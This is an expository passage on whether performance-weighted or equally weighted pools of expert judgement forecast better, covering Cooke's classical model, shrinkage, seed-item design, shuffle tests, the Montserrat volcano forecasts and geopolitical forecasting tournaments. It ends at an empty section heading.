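The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out that estimation error can explain why equal weights often beat estimated ones only if even perfect weights would gain little over equal weights. Elliott calculated upper limits on that gain in 2011 and found that it is often too small to make up for the estimation error. Claeskens and colleagues confirmed the explanation by treating the estimated weights as random when they calculated how well a combination would perform.

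Psychologists had met the same problem decades earlier when combining several pieces of information to predict an outcome. In 1974 Dawes and Corrigan gave each piece of information a random weight, fixing only whether it should raise or lower the prediction. On four datasets their formulas still beat human judges who had the same information. Hogarth (2006), in *On ignoring scientific evidence*, recounts that a journal rejected the paper as premature and that distinguished conference attendees told Dawes the results were impossible. Hogarth and Einhorn then derived general conditions under which equal weights predict almost as well as fitted ones, or better.

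One of Dawes and Corrigan's explanations was that departures from the best weights may make little practical difference. In the two-forecaster case, the excess error grows with the square of the distance from w*, so small departures add little error. With variances of 1 and 1.5, every weight between 0.5 and 0.7 gives a squared error within about 4% of the minimum.

Weights can be highly concentrated and unstable even when no forecaster is clearly better than the others, as a close parallel from weather forecasting shows. Weather forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and combine the runs. One team estimated a separate weight for each of 16 runs from 25 to 80 days of data. Most runs got no weight, a few got nearly all of it, and the favoured runs changed from day to day. Hamill (2007), in *Comments on "Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the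 Canadian Ensemble Prediction System"*, diagnosed overfitting, meaning that the weights fitted chance patterns in the training data and would do worse on new data. The comparison with expert panels is imperfect, since there is less reason to expect lasting differences in skill between runs of similar models than between people.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds a more recent, statistical explanation. Economists usually combine models that they have fitted to data, and the fitting adds noise. The paper shows that this noise can hide even large differences between two weightings of the same models, so a test may find no difference although one set of weights is better. Human experts are not fitted models, but performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools also use the same experts, so a short test may miss a real difference between them.

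*The Simulacrum* (2026) tries to improve the weight estimates by training a neural network on artificial series that mix two common forecasting models in known proportions, so the network learns to recover the right weight from the data. The method requires realistic simulated data, and nobody has a realistic way to simulate a panel of volcanologists answering ten questions. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), which studies forecasts of stock-market returns, treats equal and optimal weights as opposite extremes. Its optimal weights can be negative, unlike those in a linear pool, so one forecast can offset another's bias.

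This theory does not imply that performance weighting must fail on expert panels. The weights estimated in the economic studies typically account for how the forecasters' errors move together, which for ten forecasters means estimating 55 variances and covariances. The classical model leaves out these relationships, so it requires estimating only a score for each expert and one cutoff.

Experts in a panel also differ far more than the forecasters in the first row of the table. In the 33 panels, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. These scores are p-values, which exaggerate differences in skill, but the gap is still large. In the worked example with experts A, B and C, A's ranges missed none of the ten true values and C's missed eight, which made A's statistical accuracy about 100,000 times C's. Ten items are enough to justify giving A more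 weight than C, but not to justify giving one member of a leading group five times the weight of another because of one surprise.

### Moving the weights toward equality

Shrinkage is a compromise between estimated and equal weights. In the three cases in the table, weights halfway between equal weights and those estimated from ten questions would give squared errors of 0.62, 0.71 and 0.94. The first two errors are lower than those from either equal or estimated weights. In the third case, where one forecaster is clearly superior, the halfway weights do worse than the estimated weights but still much better than equal weights.

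Clemen and Winkler proposed a Bayesian version of this idea in 1986. As *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) describes it, the analyst starts from a prior belief that the weights are equal, or nearly so, and updates it with data. The stronger the prior belief, the more data it takes to move the weights away from equality. *L2-Relaxation* (2020) uses a single setting to move between optimal and equal weights. In 1,000 simulated datasets, a wide range of intermediate settings gave smaller forecast errors than either extreme.

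Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023), in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts' "Classical" Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, applied shrinkage to the classical model. The best-known method, due to James and Stein, would have no effect in its simplest form. It multiplies every weight by the same number, and that number cancels when the analyst rescales the weights to sum to one. Dharmarathne and colleagues therefore used a later version that shrinks unstable weights more:

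shrunk weight = M × estimated weight + (1 − M) × common value

with M = τ²/(τ² + σ²). Here τ² measures how much the experts' long-run average weights differ from one another, and σ² measures how much this expert's weight would vary from one set of seed items to another. An expert whose weight jumps around has a large σ² and a small M, so the weight moves most of the way to the common value.

Dharmarathne and colleagues tested shrinkage on two old panels with unusually many seed items, 35 and 31. They used ten items to set the weights, without a cutoff, and the rest to score the pools. In one panel, shrinkage raised statistical accuracy from 0.750 to 0.759 and informativeness from 1.04 to 1.08. In the other, it lowered statistical accuracy from 0.015 to 0.004 and raised informativeness from 0.24 to 0.28. They had expected an improvement and call the results inconclusive. Results from two more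 panels, with 20 training items each, were also inconclusive.

The test was also not strictly out of sample. The researchers estimated how unstable each weight was by drawing ten random samples of ten questions from the test items, so the shrunk weights depended on the same questions used to score them. They also compared shrunk weights only with unshrunk ones, so the results don't show whether shrinking all the way to equal weights would have been better still.

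They also tested whether shrinkage could make up for missing seed items, as when three of ten questions turn out to be unusable. In 49 panels, they compared shrunk weights based on samples of seven items with ordinary weights based on the full set, usually ten. In the median panel, the two sets of weights differed by an average of 0.01 per expert. The pools' statistical accuracy was nearly the same in most panels and much better with shrinkage in two. The ordinary weights usually gave more informative pools.

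Dharmarathne and colleagues conclude that shrinkage can remedy a shortage of seed items, but their evidence is weak. They drew 100 samples of seven items from each panel. Together these samples would cover all the panel's items, so the method used more information than an analyst with only seven items would have. They also scored the pools on the same items they used to set the weights. They acknowledge that analysts may lack the extra items needed to estimate how much the weights vary, and suggest recalculating the weights with some of the available items left out.

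### Caps, cutoffs and small groups

A cap on each expert's weight would prevent any one expert from receiving all of it. None of the cross-validation studies described above tested a cap. Its effect would depend on who receives the weight above the cap. In the worked example, A, B and C have weights of 0.85, 0.15 and 0. With a cap of 0.5, passing A's excess to the next-best expert gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Sharing it equally between B and C gives 0.5, 0.325 and 0.175, which returns C, who is badly overconfident, to the pool. The results for single-expert pools suggest that a cap would make the pool somewhat less informative, but it would also limit the damage when the highest-weighted expert scored well by luck.

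Analysts can also use non-optimised weights, which remove one source of overfitting by skipping the search for the cutoff that best suits the seed items. In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, the in-sample combined score for non-optimised weights was higher than for equal weighting in 26, lower in six and the same to two decimal places in one. Optimised global weights scored higher than equal weighting in 32. Cooke and colleagues also found that either item-specific or non-optimised weights gave the best medians as point estimates, depending on how much a few very large errors matter to the analyst. These comparisons are also in-sample, and the large cross-validation studies tested only optimised weights, so nobody knows how much of the advantage of optimising remains on new items.

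Dropping the cutoff does not make the weights much more equal, because they remain proportional to the combined score. It also does not clearly make the pool more stable. On one of de Nooy's measures of stability when seed items are removed (lower is more stable), non-optimised global weights averaged 1.31 and optimised ones 1.27, a negligible difference given how much the panels varied.

Another option is to use the seed items only to choose a group of experts and then weight the group's members equally. This suits panels like the one on ice sheets, where the items were enough to identify a leading group but not to rank its members. A single surprise would also no longer create fivefold differences in weight, though it could still determine whether an expert near the cutoff is included.

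Dropping experts still gives up some of the benefit of averaging. Suppose three members of a panel of ten have an error variance of 1 and the other seven have a larger variance v, all with independent errors. Averaging the best three gives a squared error of 1/3. Averaging all ten gives (3 + 7v)/100, which is smaller unless v exceeds about 4.3. Including the seven weaker experts therefore improves an equal average unless their typical errors are more than about twice as large as those of the best three. If the experts share many of the same errors, averaging helps less and there is more reason to be selective.

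The group also needs a rule for admission. A cutoff of 0.05 admits anyone whose answers do not clearly contradict their stated probabilities. With ten items, that includes almost half of the experts whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the true values. Dharmarathne and colleagues suggest an equivalence test, which admits only experts whose answers show that their true hit rates lie within an agreed margin of the stated ones. They would then apply classical-model weights within the group, without optimising, but the same procedure would also work with equal weights. A strict margin would probably exclude nearly everyone on a ten-item test, because even 50 items are too few to distinguish a perfectly accurate expert from a mildly overconfident one.

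### Do more seed items solve the problem?

Whether the classical model stops improving beyond some number of seed items, as Eggstaff and colleagues suggested, depends on how one averages their data. In Cooke's breakdown, the ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score tends to be highest for small training sets, while the difference between the two scores grows until there are about nine training items. Colson and Cooke add that few panels had very many seed items, so the apparent decline with the largest training sets may be due to chance.

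Using many items may also cause trouble, because a p-value measures the strength of the evidence against an expert, which grows with the number of items even if the expert's skill stays the same. The table below compares a mildly overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain 80% of the true values, with a severely overconfident one, whose ranges contain 60%. Both have exactly these hit rates at every test length, with the misses split evenly between the two ends of the range.

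| Seed items | Statistical accuracy, mildly overconfident | Statistical accuracy, severely overconfident | Ratio of weights if equally informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.006 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.0000008 | 270,000 |

As seed items accumulate, weights based on squared errors would approach stable values, such as 0.6 and 0.4 in the first case of the two-forecaster table. The classical model's weights instead move toward giving one expert all the weight. More seed items make it more likely that the best expert ranks first, but they also increase that expert's lead over colleagues who are only slightly worse. An analyst could limit this effect with an adjustment already in EXCALIBUR. When some experts skip questions, the software scores everyone's statistical accuracy as if they had all answered only as many as the expert who answered the fewest.

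The existing panels provide little evidence about the ideal number of seed items. Across Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, the correlation between the number of seed items and the out-of-sample validity index was 0.01, but the panels had only 7 to 17 items, and most had about ten. De Nooy found that item-specific pools had steadier scores in panels with 17 or more items, but found no clear trend for global weights. The equal pool's scores also became steadier from 17 items, even though its weights don't depend on the seed items. Part of the improvement must therefore come from the scoring, because removing one item from a longer test changes the score less.

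Extra seed items probably help most in panels with few good experts. In the fistula panel, performance weighting scored 0.26 times as high as equal weighting when one item set the weights. The two methods scored about the same with two to four items, and performance weighting scored 1.43 times as high with eight, though that left only two items to test it.

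## Do good scores on seed items carry over to the questions that matter?

Seed items show only who answers seed items well, no matter how many a panel has. Using those scores to weight experts on target questions assumes that experts differ in some lasting way and that those who do well on seed items also do well on target questions. There is good evidence that experts differ, but very little direct evidence that the differences carry over, because the correct answers to target questions rarely become known.

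### Shuffling the experts' answers

The random expert hypothesis holds that experts' scores differ only by chance. If that is true, it should not matter who gave which answer. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) test this in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?* For each seed item, they randomly shuffle the answers among the panel members, which creates a panel of imaginary experts whose answers come from different real experts. They repeat this 1,000 times and compare the real panel's scores with those of the shuffled panels.

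Shuffling changes the scores because it spreads the mistakes among the experts. Suppose a panel has two experts and ten seed items. The true values fall into one expert's bins as (1, 4, 4, 1), which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.83, and into the other's as (4, 1, 1, 4), which gives 0.000005. The average is 0.41. A shuffle that divides the mistakes almost evenly might produce (2, 3, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 2, 3), which score 0.10 and 0.002, for an average of 0.05. If a real panel's average is well above its shuffled averages, the mistakes must be concentrated in particular experts.

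Cooke and colleagues ran the test on 49 panels. The real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the median of the shuffled averages in 42 panels and above their 95th percentile in 20. By chance, only two or three panels would be expected above the 95th percentile, and the probability of 20 or more is about one in 15 trillion. Panels with more seed items tended to rank higher among their shuffled versions (the rank correlation was 0.40), as expected if more items make real differences easier to detect. Because the test uses all the seed items at once, it does not depend on the two-item test sets that weaken the cross-validation results.

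Some panels look like chance. Seven of the 49 fall below the shuffled median, where a pure-chance panel would land half the time, which suggests that up to about 14 panels, or 29%, are chance. Cooke and colleagues put the share at about a fifth, because the 49 p-values add up to 10.6. But their method understates the share. If every panel were pure chance, the p-values would average one half, and the method would put the share at only 50%.

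The evidence is stronger for bad experts than for good ones. In 17 of the 44 panels that Marti and colleagues examined, the worst expert scored below the worst shuffled expert in at least 95% of the shuffles. The best expert beat the best shuffled expert that often in only 10 panels. Experts in 17 of the 44 panels had given five percentiles instead of three. When Marti and colleagues scored those panels on all five, the result for the worst expert was still significant (p = 0.001), but the result for the best was not (p = 0.17).

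The scale may explain part of this contrast, since a score cannot exceed 1 but can fall to a billionth. Even so, the pattern supports using seed items to screen out poor experts more than it supports giving all the weight to the top scorer.

### Does this rule out equal weighting?

Marti and colleagues argue that rejecting the random expert hypothesis would mean rejecting equal weighting, and Cooke and colleagues repeat the argument. Shuffling answers among the experts leaves the equal-weight pool unchanged, because the pool depends only on the answers to each question, not on who gave them. They infer that anyone who considers equal weighting at least as good as performance weighting must accept the hypothesis.

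The inference fails because an analyst can believe that the experts differ and still weight them equally if they think ten seed items are too few to estimate the differences well.

The table lists the counterexamples, the seven panels in which equal weighting outperformed performance weighting in Colson and Cooke's cross-validation. The last column gives the share of shuffled panels whose average statistical accuracy was lower than the real panel's, according to Marti and colleagues.

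| Panel | Out-of-sample validity index | Shuffled panels with a lower average |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical procedures | 0.44 | 91% |
| Chronic wasting disease in deer | 0.68 | 83% |
| Underground gas pipes | 0.79 | 21% |
| Volcanic hazards near Naples | 0.84 | 98% |
| Ice sheets | 0.88 | 95% |
| Volcanic eruptions in Iceland | 0.89 | 86% |
| Errors by air traffic controllers | 0.997 | 96% |

In six of the seven, the experts probably did differ, but equal weighting still won or tied. Conversely, performance weighting won in two of the panels that assessed foundation grants, one on tobacco and one on child health insurance in Washington, even though both had lower averages than most of their shuffled versions. A single panel's index is noisy, so we can learn little from these cases about why either scheme won. But they do show that evidence that experts differ is not evidence about which pool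 will do better.

Marti and colleagues also suggest, based on their result, that performance weighting is better in statistical accuracy as well as informativeness, though they leave the proof to later research. In the cross-validation of the 49 panels, however, the equal pools were more accurate on new items.

### Lasting skill, a bad day or a habit?

Marti and colleagues count a good day or trouble at home among the chance influences that could explain differences in scores, but the shuffle test cannot separate these from lasting skill. An expert who is tired for a whole session gives worse answers to all the seed items, which looks the same in the test as being consistently bad. Researchers would have to test the same people on different days to tell the difference. Related seed items create a similar problem, because one wrong belief about a region can spoil several of an expert's answers.

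A bad day is less of a problem for the panel's own purposes if the experts answer the target questions in the same session, since it then affects those answers too. Hanea and Nane worry, though, that experts concentrate less toward the end of a questionnaire. Some questionnaires they describe put all the seed items first, so the scores would come from experts who are fresh and the target answers from experts who are tired. Others mix the seed items with the target questions at random, which avoids this problem.

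The differences could also come from a general habit of giving narrow ranges instead of from knowledge of the subject. Suppose two experts know the same amount and their best estimates are equally good, with normally distributed errors. One gives correct 90% ranges and the other gives ranges half as wide. The narrower ranges contain the true value only 59% of the time, about as often as those of Cooke's severely overconfident expert, and would usually earn a much lower score.

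Data from a forecasting tournament fit this explanation. If people gave wider ranges when they knew less, those with wide ranges would tend to be less accurate. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues looked for this pattern in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, among people who had each forecast at least 20 political, economic or military events. By the usual two-sided test, the width of a person's ranges did not correlate significantly with either accuracy or calibration. With at most 53 people, the test could have missed a weak relationship. The ranges were also for probabilities of events, not quantities.

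The habit can't be completely general, however, or success on general-knowledge questions would predict success in an expert's own field, which it does not.

An expert's habit of giving ranges that are too narrow probably carries over to the target questions, so seed scores would be useful even if they measured nothing else. But the best response to this habit would be to widen the expert's ranges and keep the expert. Hartley and French's Bayesian model makes corrections of this general kind. The classical model can only reduce the expert's weight, which also reduces the influence of their best estimates, even when those are good.

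### The 2015 debate

Bolger and Rowe (2015) opened an exchange on these questions in the journal *Risk Analysis* with a critique of the classical model and closed it with a rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data*. They argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because they require a reliable and valid measure of expertise, which is very hard to construct. They directed the argument at the classical model but extended it to any scheme in which an outsider imposes unequal weights. They recommended instead that experts who disagree talk until they reach a joint answer, and so settle among themselves whose opinion counts for more.

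In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2015) replied that extensive public data on expert performance had "played no role in their evaluation". Cooke cites, among other works, assessments of a volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat and the cross-validation by Eggstaff and colleagues.

The reply answers only half of the critique. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Cross-validation scores only seed items, so it can provide evidence of reliability but not of validity for target questions. Bolger and Rowe state in the subtitle of their rejoinder that only experimental evidence will settle the matter.

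But the critique does not show that equal weighting is better, either. Without answers to the target questions, it is just as hard to show that equal weights or discussion work well on them. In a response to the exchange, Hanea and colleagues share Bolger and Rowe's concern about the lack of validation on real target questions, but they consider well-designed cross-validation better than none. They also accept discussion but not the push for consensus, because pushing for it makes the result hard to check or reproduce and can lead to groupthink. They favour a procedure like that of the Great Barrier Reef study, in which experts revise their answers privately after the discussion.

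Winkler (2015), in *Equal Versus Differential Weighting in Combining Forecasts*, considered informativeness more important than calibration in most cases. If he is right, performance weighting's out-of-sample record looks better, because its only advantage in the recent panels is narrower ranges. Hanea and colleagues disagree and would value confidence only in well-calibrated experts. Morgan warned that combining experts' answers can hide an outlier's view. Performance weighting makes this worse when it gives the outlier no weight, although an analyst can always publish the individual answers next to the pooled one.

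The kind of experiment that Bolger and Rowe call for would be fairly simple. Researchers could give many panels target questions that will have answers within a year, fix the performance weights and equal weights in advance, and score both pools once the answers are known. The results would apply most directly to other short-horizon questions, but they would at least concern questions that nobody had chosen as seed items.

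### What makes a seed item representative?

Until there are more such results, the case for applying seed scores to target questions depends on how closely the seed questions resemble the target questions. Hanea and Nane call the link between them one of the main assumptions of the classical model. Their ranking of seed items puts predictions from the panel's own subject first, and these resemble the target questions both in subject and in requiring a prediction.

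Whether a seed item belongs to the panel's own subject depends on the target question. Suppose the analyst has unpublished reports on salmonella outbreaks in several Dutch provinces. Hanea and Nane count these as the same subject if the target question is about infections in those provinces, but as a neighbouring subject if it is about infections in the whole country or the European Union. An expert with local knowledge may know little about infections across these larger areas.

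Sometimes seed items can only be drawn from a neighbouring subject. In one of Hanea and Nane's cases, the target questions concerned a parasite that had recently appeared in a species of oyster, so nobody had data on the combination. The analysts used seed items about the same parasite in another oyster, and about a related parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane write that "we are yet to learn" how well experts can extend their knowledge in this way.

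A panel whose target questions cross several disciplines needs seed items from each of them, because otherwise an expert could earn weight in one discipline and have it applied in another. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels where resources allow. For a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, they recommend at least 15 seed items, based on experience rather than studies of how experts behave. Cooke originally advised eight to ten.

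The kind of answer a seed item requires matters as much as its subject. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to transfer to another, and they want seed items in exactly the same format as the target questions. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at stating percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities.

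That finding limits Cooke's reassurance that experts chosen for their accuracy would at worst do no better on new items than randomly chosen ones. This is reasonable when the seed items and the target questions are of the same kind. But if experts who do better on the seed items tend to do worse on the target questions, the chosen experts will do worse than a random selection.

The format rule also limits which panels can use the method in its usual form. Questions about the probability of an event require a different version of the classical model, with a different calibration score, and Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two types of question in one exercise. The version for events has rarely been used, needs many more seed items to give reliable scores, and is not part of EXCALIBUR.

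Seed and target questions can also differ in the period they cover, even when both are called predictions. In Hanea and Nane's vaccination example, a panel meeting in 2019 predicts the percentages that a forthcoming World Health Organization report will give for 2015 to 2018, while the target question is about 2030. An expert who follows the field closely could do very well on the recent percentages without any special insight into how they will change.

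Longer horizons also call for wider ranges. If the percentage drifts at random from year to year, its typical change over eleven years is about 3.3 (the square root of 11) times its typical change over one year. An analyst can't tell from seed items about the recent past whether an expert widens the ranges enough. To test this, the analyst would need forecasts the same experts made years earlier, or would have to wait years to score new ones.

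The choice of items strongly affects the weights, so the person who chooses them has considerable influence over the result. Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on the best set of items for the 2018 ice-sheet panel took longer than generating them. Hanea and Nane recommend that analysts consult one or two specialists, who then cannot serve as experts on the panel. They also recommend that analysts publish all the questions and the type of each seed item. Other researchers could then check whether the items resemble the target questions, and whether another equally reasonable selection would have changed the weights.

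### Target questions with known answers

The most extensive record of target questions that later got answers comes from the volcano on Montserrat, which began erupting in 1995. A scientific panel has assessed the danger since late 1997. Its members give probabilities for hazards such as a large explosion or the collapse of the lava dome, usually over the next 12 months, and the panel uses the classical model to combine them.

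In *Risk assessment case history*, Aspinall and Wadge (2015) compared 110 of these probabilities with what happened. They used the Brier skill score, which is positive when a forecast has a lower Brier score than a baseline forecast. Of the 75 forecasts about hazards that threatened lives, 83% had positive scores.

This is a test on target questions, but the baseline was an "uninformed" forecast rather than the equal pool. The result therefore shows that the panel knew something about the volcano, but not whether the weights helped. Much of the success could also be due to an easy-to-beat baseline. If the baseline gave each event a 50% chance, for example, any forecast on the correct side of 50% would have beaten it, and an equal pool would probably have been on the correct side nearly as often. The forecasts also concern a single volcano, and many cover overlapping periods, so they amount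 to far fewer than 75 independent tests.

The Montserrat assessments may not test concentrated weights. Cooke noted in 2008 that Aspinall, who has long worked on them, prefers to set the cutoff low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Researchers who had the panel members' individual probabilities could compute the equal-weight pool for the same 110 events and compare it with the performance-weighted pool.

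The answers to more target questions are now becoming known. Government agencies measure the fish catches and angling days that the Great Lakes panel forecast for 2025, so researchers should soon be able to score both pools on them, if they can't already. The four panels on antibiotic resistance in European countries also answered questions about the future.

Even a large collection of such results would be a skewed sample, because the target questions that get answered are mostly about measurable quantities in the near future, which most resemble seed items. Success on them would be weaker evidence of success on questions that only expert panels can address, such as the state of the ice sheets in 2100.

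### Experts who share the same errors

Experts' errors may be more or less correlated on target questions than on seed items. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, notes that most mathematical methods of combining experts' judgements assume the experts are independent. In practice, panel members have often trained in the same places and read the same papers.

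Shared errors reduce the number of opinions that a panel really contains. If n equally good experts give best estimates whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones. Equal weighting gains most of its accuracy from errors that cancel out, so it loses much of its advantage on such a panel. Performance weighting has a different weakness. If several experts rely on the same source, and that source happens to be right about the seed items, they all gain weight together, and the pool may then contain little besides that one source.

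Cooke and colleagues report that Wilson's work on the older Delft panels found that equal weighting performed worse, but that few experts had highly correlated errors. The low number of such experts is only mildly reassuring, because a typical panel has too few seed items to detect moderate correlations. With ten seed items, the correlation between two experts' errors has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Correlations of 0.3 would usually go unnoticed, even though they would reduce ten experts to the equivalent of fewer than three.

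Hanea and colleagues found little sign in the tournament that discussion led group members to share errors. The dependence between members' forecasts was effectively the same before and after they discussed the questions.

Experts' errors can also be much more alike on the target question than their answers to the seed items suggest. Experts may draw on separate experience for seed items about recent measurements, but all rely on the same few models for a target question about the distant future.

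## What happens when forecasters are scored on many questions over years?

Expert panels seldom learn the answers to their target questions, but people who forecast elections, inflation or epidemics learn the outcomes within weeks or months. Researchers can therefore use past forecasts to weight the forecasters, then test those weights on later forecasts of the same kind, without any seed items. Weights based on track records have often beaten equal weighting by a wide margin in geopolitical tournaments, but they have sometimes made the pooled forecast worse in economic surveys and epidemic forecasting.

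Most tournament questions ask for the probability of an event. Researchers grade the answers with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

### Selecting the best forecasters

The largest body of evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams made forecasts on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, picked the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together the following year. An equally weighted average of their forecasts is in effect a performance-weighted pool in which everyone else has a weight of zero.

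After a year with 85 scored questions, the project chose its first 60 superforecasters and tested them on 114 new ones (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The table gives average Brier penalties in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| When people made the forecast | Untrained individuals | Trained ordinary teams | Superforecasters |
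|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Last week | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last week. But these are averages of individual scores, so they show which forecasters were accurate, not which pooled forecasts were. The superforecasters also had exceptionally good teammates, which may explain part of their lead.

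*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared pooled forecasts from elite and ordinary crowds. It used the first three seasons to identify elite forecasters and the fourth to test them. Some elite forecasters stated probabilities in teams, while others traded in a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast. In both settings, the elite crowd was more accurate than an ordinary crowd three times its size. The elite traders worked individually, so teamwork during that season can't explain the whole advantage, although some may have learned from elite teammates earlier.

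Selecting forecasters for their past accuracy works only if their skill lasts. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters as a group stayed highly accurate for two years running, although people chosen for extreme results would be expected to fall back toward the average. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which covers Philip Tetlock's book on the Good Judgment Project, gives a correlation of 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year and the next. About 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept their status, so some individuals did slip. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the same figure and notes some regression to the mean.

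Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.65 between years, only about a quarter of the top 2% would stay in the top 2% the next year. Either the elite teams made their members better, or the status was easier to keep than to earn. A correlation of 0.65 is still high enough to make one year's scores a useful guide to the next year's.

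The project also weighted its ordinary forecasters. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, prediction markets were more accurate than a simple mean of people's stated probabilities. Teams' stated probabilities beat the markets once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. Pavel Atanasov explained in Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* that the weights drew on people's behaviour as well as their records. The improvement came from all three changes together, so it does not measure the effect of weighting alone.

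### Weighting people by what they add to the crowd

A forecaster can score well just by agreeing with a good crowd. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed weighting forecasters by how much they improve the crowd's average rather than by their individual scores.

Budescu and Chen weight people by how much they improve the group's average forecast. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their average is 0.7, which has a penalty of 0.18 if the event happens. Without the first person, the average would be 0.6 and the penalty 0.32, so the first person contributed 0.14. If the event does not happen, the same forecast contributes −0.26. Budescu and Chen average these contributions over every question a person answered. Anyone with a negative average gets no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their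 averages.

They tested the rule on a public website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 events between July 2010 and January 2012. They set weights only for the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, leaving out one event at a time. They scored forecasts from 0 to 100, and the table gives these scores as Brier penalties.

| Pool | People with weight | Mean Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
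| Contribution weights | 220 | 0.23 |
| Equal weights for people with positive contributions | 220 | 0.27 |
| Equal weights for everyone with ten or more answers | 420 | 0.33 |
| Weights from past scores, best 220 only | 220 | 0.40 |
| Weights from past scores | 420 | 0.45 |

Contribution weights lowered the penalty by 28% compared with equal weights. About 60% of that reduction came from choosing which forecasters to include, and the rest came from weighting them unequally.

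Weights based on past scores did worse than equal weights, mostly because of a few very bad forecasts. Giving weight to only the best 220 forecasters produced a lower penalty than equal weighting on the median event (0.22 against 0.25) but a higher one on the worst event (1.81 against 1.17).

Leaving out one event at a time may handicap performance weights, as Cooke objects, but contribution weights still outperformed equal weights. They did so again on 90 new events, scoring better on 71 of them, when Budescu and Chen updated the weights as each event resolved. Budescu and Chen report an average improvement of 39%, but the mean scores they give imply 26% by the formula they used for the first 104 events.

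The gains varied by subject. The penalty fell from 0.31 to 0.18 on 49 new political events but rose from 0.33 to 0.43 on 16 economic events.

Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues, in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, applied the same rules to eight groups from the tournament. Each group had 80 to 157 people who had answered at least 20 questions. The table again shows their scores converted to Brier penalties.

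| Group | Equal weights | Past-score weights | Contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, individuals, untrained | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 2012–13, individuals, trained | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 2012–13, teams, untrained | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 2012–13, teams, trained | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2013–14, individuals, untrained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 2013–14, individuals, trained | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
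| 2013–14, teams without a coach | 0.094 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| 2013–14, teams with a coach | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.087 |

Contribution weights did best in all eight groups. Past-score weights, which had failed on the public website, beat equal weights in seven. One likely reason is that these forecasters had longer records.

In the second year, contribution weights lowered the penalty by 38% among untrained individuals but by only 10% and 11% in the two sets of teams. These results do not support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the weights work best when training or teamwork has given the crowd expertise. Team members share information, which improves the equal average and leaves less for the weights to correct.

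It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from finding knowledgeable people. Averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%, because each person holds only part of the evidence and is rightly cautious. In the example with three people, the one who said 0.9 makes a positive contribution on average whenever such events happen more than 65% of the time. So if the crowd is too cautious, contribution weights favour bold forecasters, which pushes the pool toward 0 or 1.

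An analyst can correct an underconfident crowd forecast without weighting its members unequally. If events to which a crowd gives 70% happen 90% of the time, raising the forecast to 90% lowers the expected penalty by 31%, from 0.26 to 0.18. That reduction is about as large as the gain on the public website. Neither Budescu and Chen nor Chen and colleagues compare contribution weights with an equal average corrected this way, so their results probably overstate the value of unequal weights.

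### The classical model and discussion in the tournament

Hanea and colleagues ran smaller groups of about ten people in the same tournament. As in the Great Barrier Reef study, the members revised their answers in private after a discussion. From the third year, the researchers put the previous year's best performers into one group without telling them. That group had a lower Brier score than the others in 2013–14, though the difference was not statistically significant. It also led in the other years.

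In 2013–14 the researchers also had enough data to weight the members of this group with the classical model's version for event probabilities. The weights improved the group's Brier score slightly, but the difference was again not significant, and it was in-sample. A benefit from weighting is hard to show in a group of only good forecasters, because the selection has already removed most of the people whom the weights would have discounted.

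Discussion seems to have helped more. Most people whose average score changed between rounds improved, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. But no comparison group answered twice without discussing, so some of the improvement might have come from seeing the questions a second time. Commenting and accuracy might also be linked because keen forecasters both comment more and forecast better.

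### Weights without a track record

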